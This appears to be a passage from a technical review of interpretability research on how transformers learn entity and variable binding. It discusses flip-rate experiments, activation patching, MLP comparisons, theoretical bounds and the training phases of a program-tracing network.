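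Li and Webb looked for something like the binding vectors in pretrained models. They averaged the activations at the last token over prompts that ask about the first entity (m₁) and over prompts that ask about the second (m₂). To redirect a question from the first pair to the second, they computed

h\* = h − m₁ + m₂

A flip means the network now gives the other entity's attribute. The paper estimated m₁ and m₂ on half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the vectors can't depend on particular entities. It calls the test entities novel but does not say that the network had never seen them in training.

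The flip rate was 100 percent when no tokens were tied to a role and 44 percent when all were. It was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near the maximum with every larger vocabulary. The paper doesn't report what happened with fewer training examples in this task.

The rate for five tokens may be low because a network could memorise all the prompts, of which there are at most 800 (20 ordered pairs of entities multiplied by 20 of attributes and two questions). Half of such a small vocabulary also contains only two or three entities for estimating the vectors.

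The drop to 44 percent is harder to interpret. In the pattern task, a token's role reveals the pattern. In the binding task, knowing that "Alice" is always an entity doesn't reveal whether she is friendly or tall, so tying tokens to roles provides no obvious shortcut. If the researchers again tested prompts with reversed roles, attributes would appear where the network had seen only entities, and the drop could reflect unfamiliar input rather than a different way of binding. Names and countries in ordinary text are also mostly tied to their roles, yet Feng and Steinhardt could exchange their tags almost perfectly in pretrained models.

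Li and Webb used patching to test what kind of information the last token receives. The prompts "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" have the same answer, but Alice belongs to the first pair in one and the second pair in the other. They patched the outputs of attention heads at the last token from the first prompt into the second. If a head carries "first pair", the patch should push the answer from "friendly" to "tall", the attribute in the second prompt's first pair. Two heads in the first layer had this effect. In a second test, they exchanged only the attributes and found that heads in later layers carry the attribute itself.

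The network thus finds the place of the pair first and then its content, much like the lookbacks in larger models. But the first pair always occupies the first two tokens, so an abstract tag, an order index and a token position would all give the same result. The swap also changes only the question's side of the match. Feng and Steinhardt had changed the tags on the entities and attributes themselves, which tests more directly whether an entity and its attribute share a tag.

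Another experiment shows why a varied layout matters. *Seeing to Generalize* trained a 12-layer transformer to find an item through an object's colour and shape, using at most eight objects, and tested it on longer lists:

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens between the objects | 57.5% |
| Images, then images and text | 69.5% |
| Images, text and meaningless tokens | 83.6% |

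When trained only on meaningless tokens, the network relied mainly on position. It didn't switch to matching content until it was trained on images. The architecture was the same, so these results support the emphasis on data. But the details of the mechanism also varied with the random starting weights, so the data didn't completely determine the mechanism.

### Does architecture matter?

Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem useful for symbolic processing. In the pattern task, the flip rate stayed at 100 percent when each position had its own MLP weights or when queries, keys and values shared one matrix. It averaged about 90 percent when a small network replaced the dot product that computes attention scores. All these networks had a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a size at which the ordinary transformer also reaches 100 percent. The comparison therefore doesn't test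 whether these features help when the data are less diverse, for example with a vocabulary of 100 to 500 tokens.

They also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention and receives all the tokens as a single vector of 1,024 numbers, 64 for each of 16 positions. Its flip rate was 100 percent in both tasks, and tying tokens to roles lowered the rate in the pattern task, as it had in the transformer. The MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to master the patterns, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

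This shows that attention isn't necessary for these two tasks. It is weaker evidence that an MLP binds with tags. The MLP has separate weights for each position, so it can learn a fixed rule: if the fifth token equals the first, output the second, and otherwise output the fourth. This rule requires a switch between two positions but no tags on the attributes. The researchers also had to add their vector to the MLP's whole internal state, because it has no separate activation for each token. The vector could therefore have flipped the switch, which would change the answer just as exchanging two tags would. A rule for fixed positions would fail in ordinary text, where the relevant words can be anywhere.

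Theory gives another reason for caution. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied networks that have to apply patterns to tokens absent from training. They proved that standard MLPs fail at this however much data they get. Their proof for transformers concerns a very wide network with one layer, in which only the final weights learn. With high probability, its error is at most

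C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, C is a constant, δ relates to the chance that the bound fails, and ρ measures the diversity of the tokens. If a pattern draws two different tokens at random from a vocabulary of V, ρ is V/2. Increasing the vocabulary from 100 tokens to 10,000 makes the second term ten times smaller, while adding examples with the same 100 tokens doesn't reduce it. The formula is therefore consistent with Li and Webb on the value of diversity, although the theory conflicts with them on MLPs.

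*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) challenges the negative result with an experiment. It trained an MLP on half of a set of symbols to tell whether two symbols are the same, then tested it on the other half. When the full set had more than about 4,096 symbols, the MLP was almost always right. If both results are correct, this MLP must fall outside the assumptions of the proof. The flip rates don't settle which networks can handle new tokens, because the paper that reports them doesn't mention holding any tokens out of training.

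Architecture can also affect how much data a network needs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added one or two adjustable numbers to each attention head and reduced the data needed for such tasks by about a factor of ten.

Network size matters too. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer with half a million weights had a flip rate of 96 percent when it first mastered the patterns, while the 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0 percent. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

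Larger models seem to learn binding better from ordinary text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed the Pythia models through pretraining. They probed a middle layer at the end of a question about one of six pairs. Accuracy rose to between 65 and 71 percent in models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, but stayed near the 17 percent expected from guessing in models with 160 and 410 million. All the Pythia models learn from the same collection of text, so its diversity alone can't explain the difference. The probe reads the answer and not a tag, so the small models may have failed at retrieval instead of binding. Small models also have to learn everything else in the text, while an artificial task lets a network use all its weights for one purpose.

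### Following variables through a program

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses a harder task. Each program has 16 lines that each set a variable to a digit or another variable, and a final line that names the variable whose value the network must give. If a program contains "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", the value of w is 2. The network has to follow up to four such steps and ignore other chains, some of which branch off from the right one.

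The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 programs. It learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with a digit, but not systematically the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often gives the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

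Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases. When the researchers left 10 percent of the combinations of variables and digits out of training, the network still learned to handle them.

To trace the final mechanism, they changed the digit at the start of a chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original. In the example, attention heads in the middle layers copy the 2 to "k" in "j = k" and then to "j" in "w = j". Heads in the last layers copy the 2 to the end of the question.

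The tokens to the right of the equals signs represent the digit in a subspace of ten PCA directions and the name of the variable on the left in a separate subspace of 26. Swapping only the digit part between programs gave the predicted answer in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87 percent. The tokens therefore link each value to its variable by name, which is closer to the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found for lettered options than to an order index. The network has room to represent each name because there are only 26.

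The network also keeps its early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, it still tends to copy the digit from there without following the chain. For such programs, accuracy drops sharply when there are fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, whereas the general mechanism works for lengths from 2 to 25. This mixture of mechanisms resembles the one that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in pretrained models.

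In both studies, the networks learned shortcuts first when the data allowed them. Wu and colleagues initially tried programs with shorter chains and fewer distractors, but the networks solved them without tracking variables. The researchers therefore made a chain's chance of growing proportional to the cube of its length, which produces several long chains in one program. They don't report how each change to the data affected the mechanism, so their study is less precise evidence for the role of data than the flip rates are.

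Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason for the delay. A network adjusts an attention score s in proportion to how much weight the token already receives. If a common symbol such as "=" has a much higher score s′, the right token's weight is roughly

A ≈ exp(−(s′ − s))

With a gap of 5, this is 0.7 percent, so the network learns very slowly to attend to the right token. In the small transformer trained on artificial code, the learning signal for variables was weak at first and then rose suddenly. This could explain the long second phase in the programs, though the shortcut there relies on early digits rather than punctuation.

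### From one relation to several

Neither Li and Webb nor Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a network on texts in which one entity has several relations. Li and Webb's prompts contain no relation word and give each entity one attribute, and assignment is the only relation in Wu, Geiger and Millière's programs. Both studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about a relation index.

Training would first have to include questions that an entity index can't answer, such as where the radio was designed. Even then, a network could answer by matching the word "designed" in the question with the same word in the text. If the data contain only a few relations with fixed wording, the network could learn a separate direction for each, as the program network seems to do for its 26 variable names. An index that records order would be more useful if the data included many relations and left some unstated,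 as in a table row or the one-shot queries of Dai and colleagues. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) also found that what transformers learn depends on the structure of the task, in arithmetic problems whose symbols change meaning between sequences.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* shows that a small network can learn an additive code from scratch. To find out which training data produce this code, researchers could vary the number of relation words and the order in which texts introduce them. They could then estimate the shift from "designed in" to "exported to" on the first two products and measure its flip rate on the third.

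Researchers could also leave one cell of the grid out of all the training questions, for instance the fourth relation of the third entity. A network with an additive code could still answer questions about that cell by combining the entity and relation indices it had learned separately. If the network instead used twelve unrelated tags, one per cell, no training question would have taught it the tag for the missing cell.
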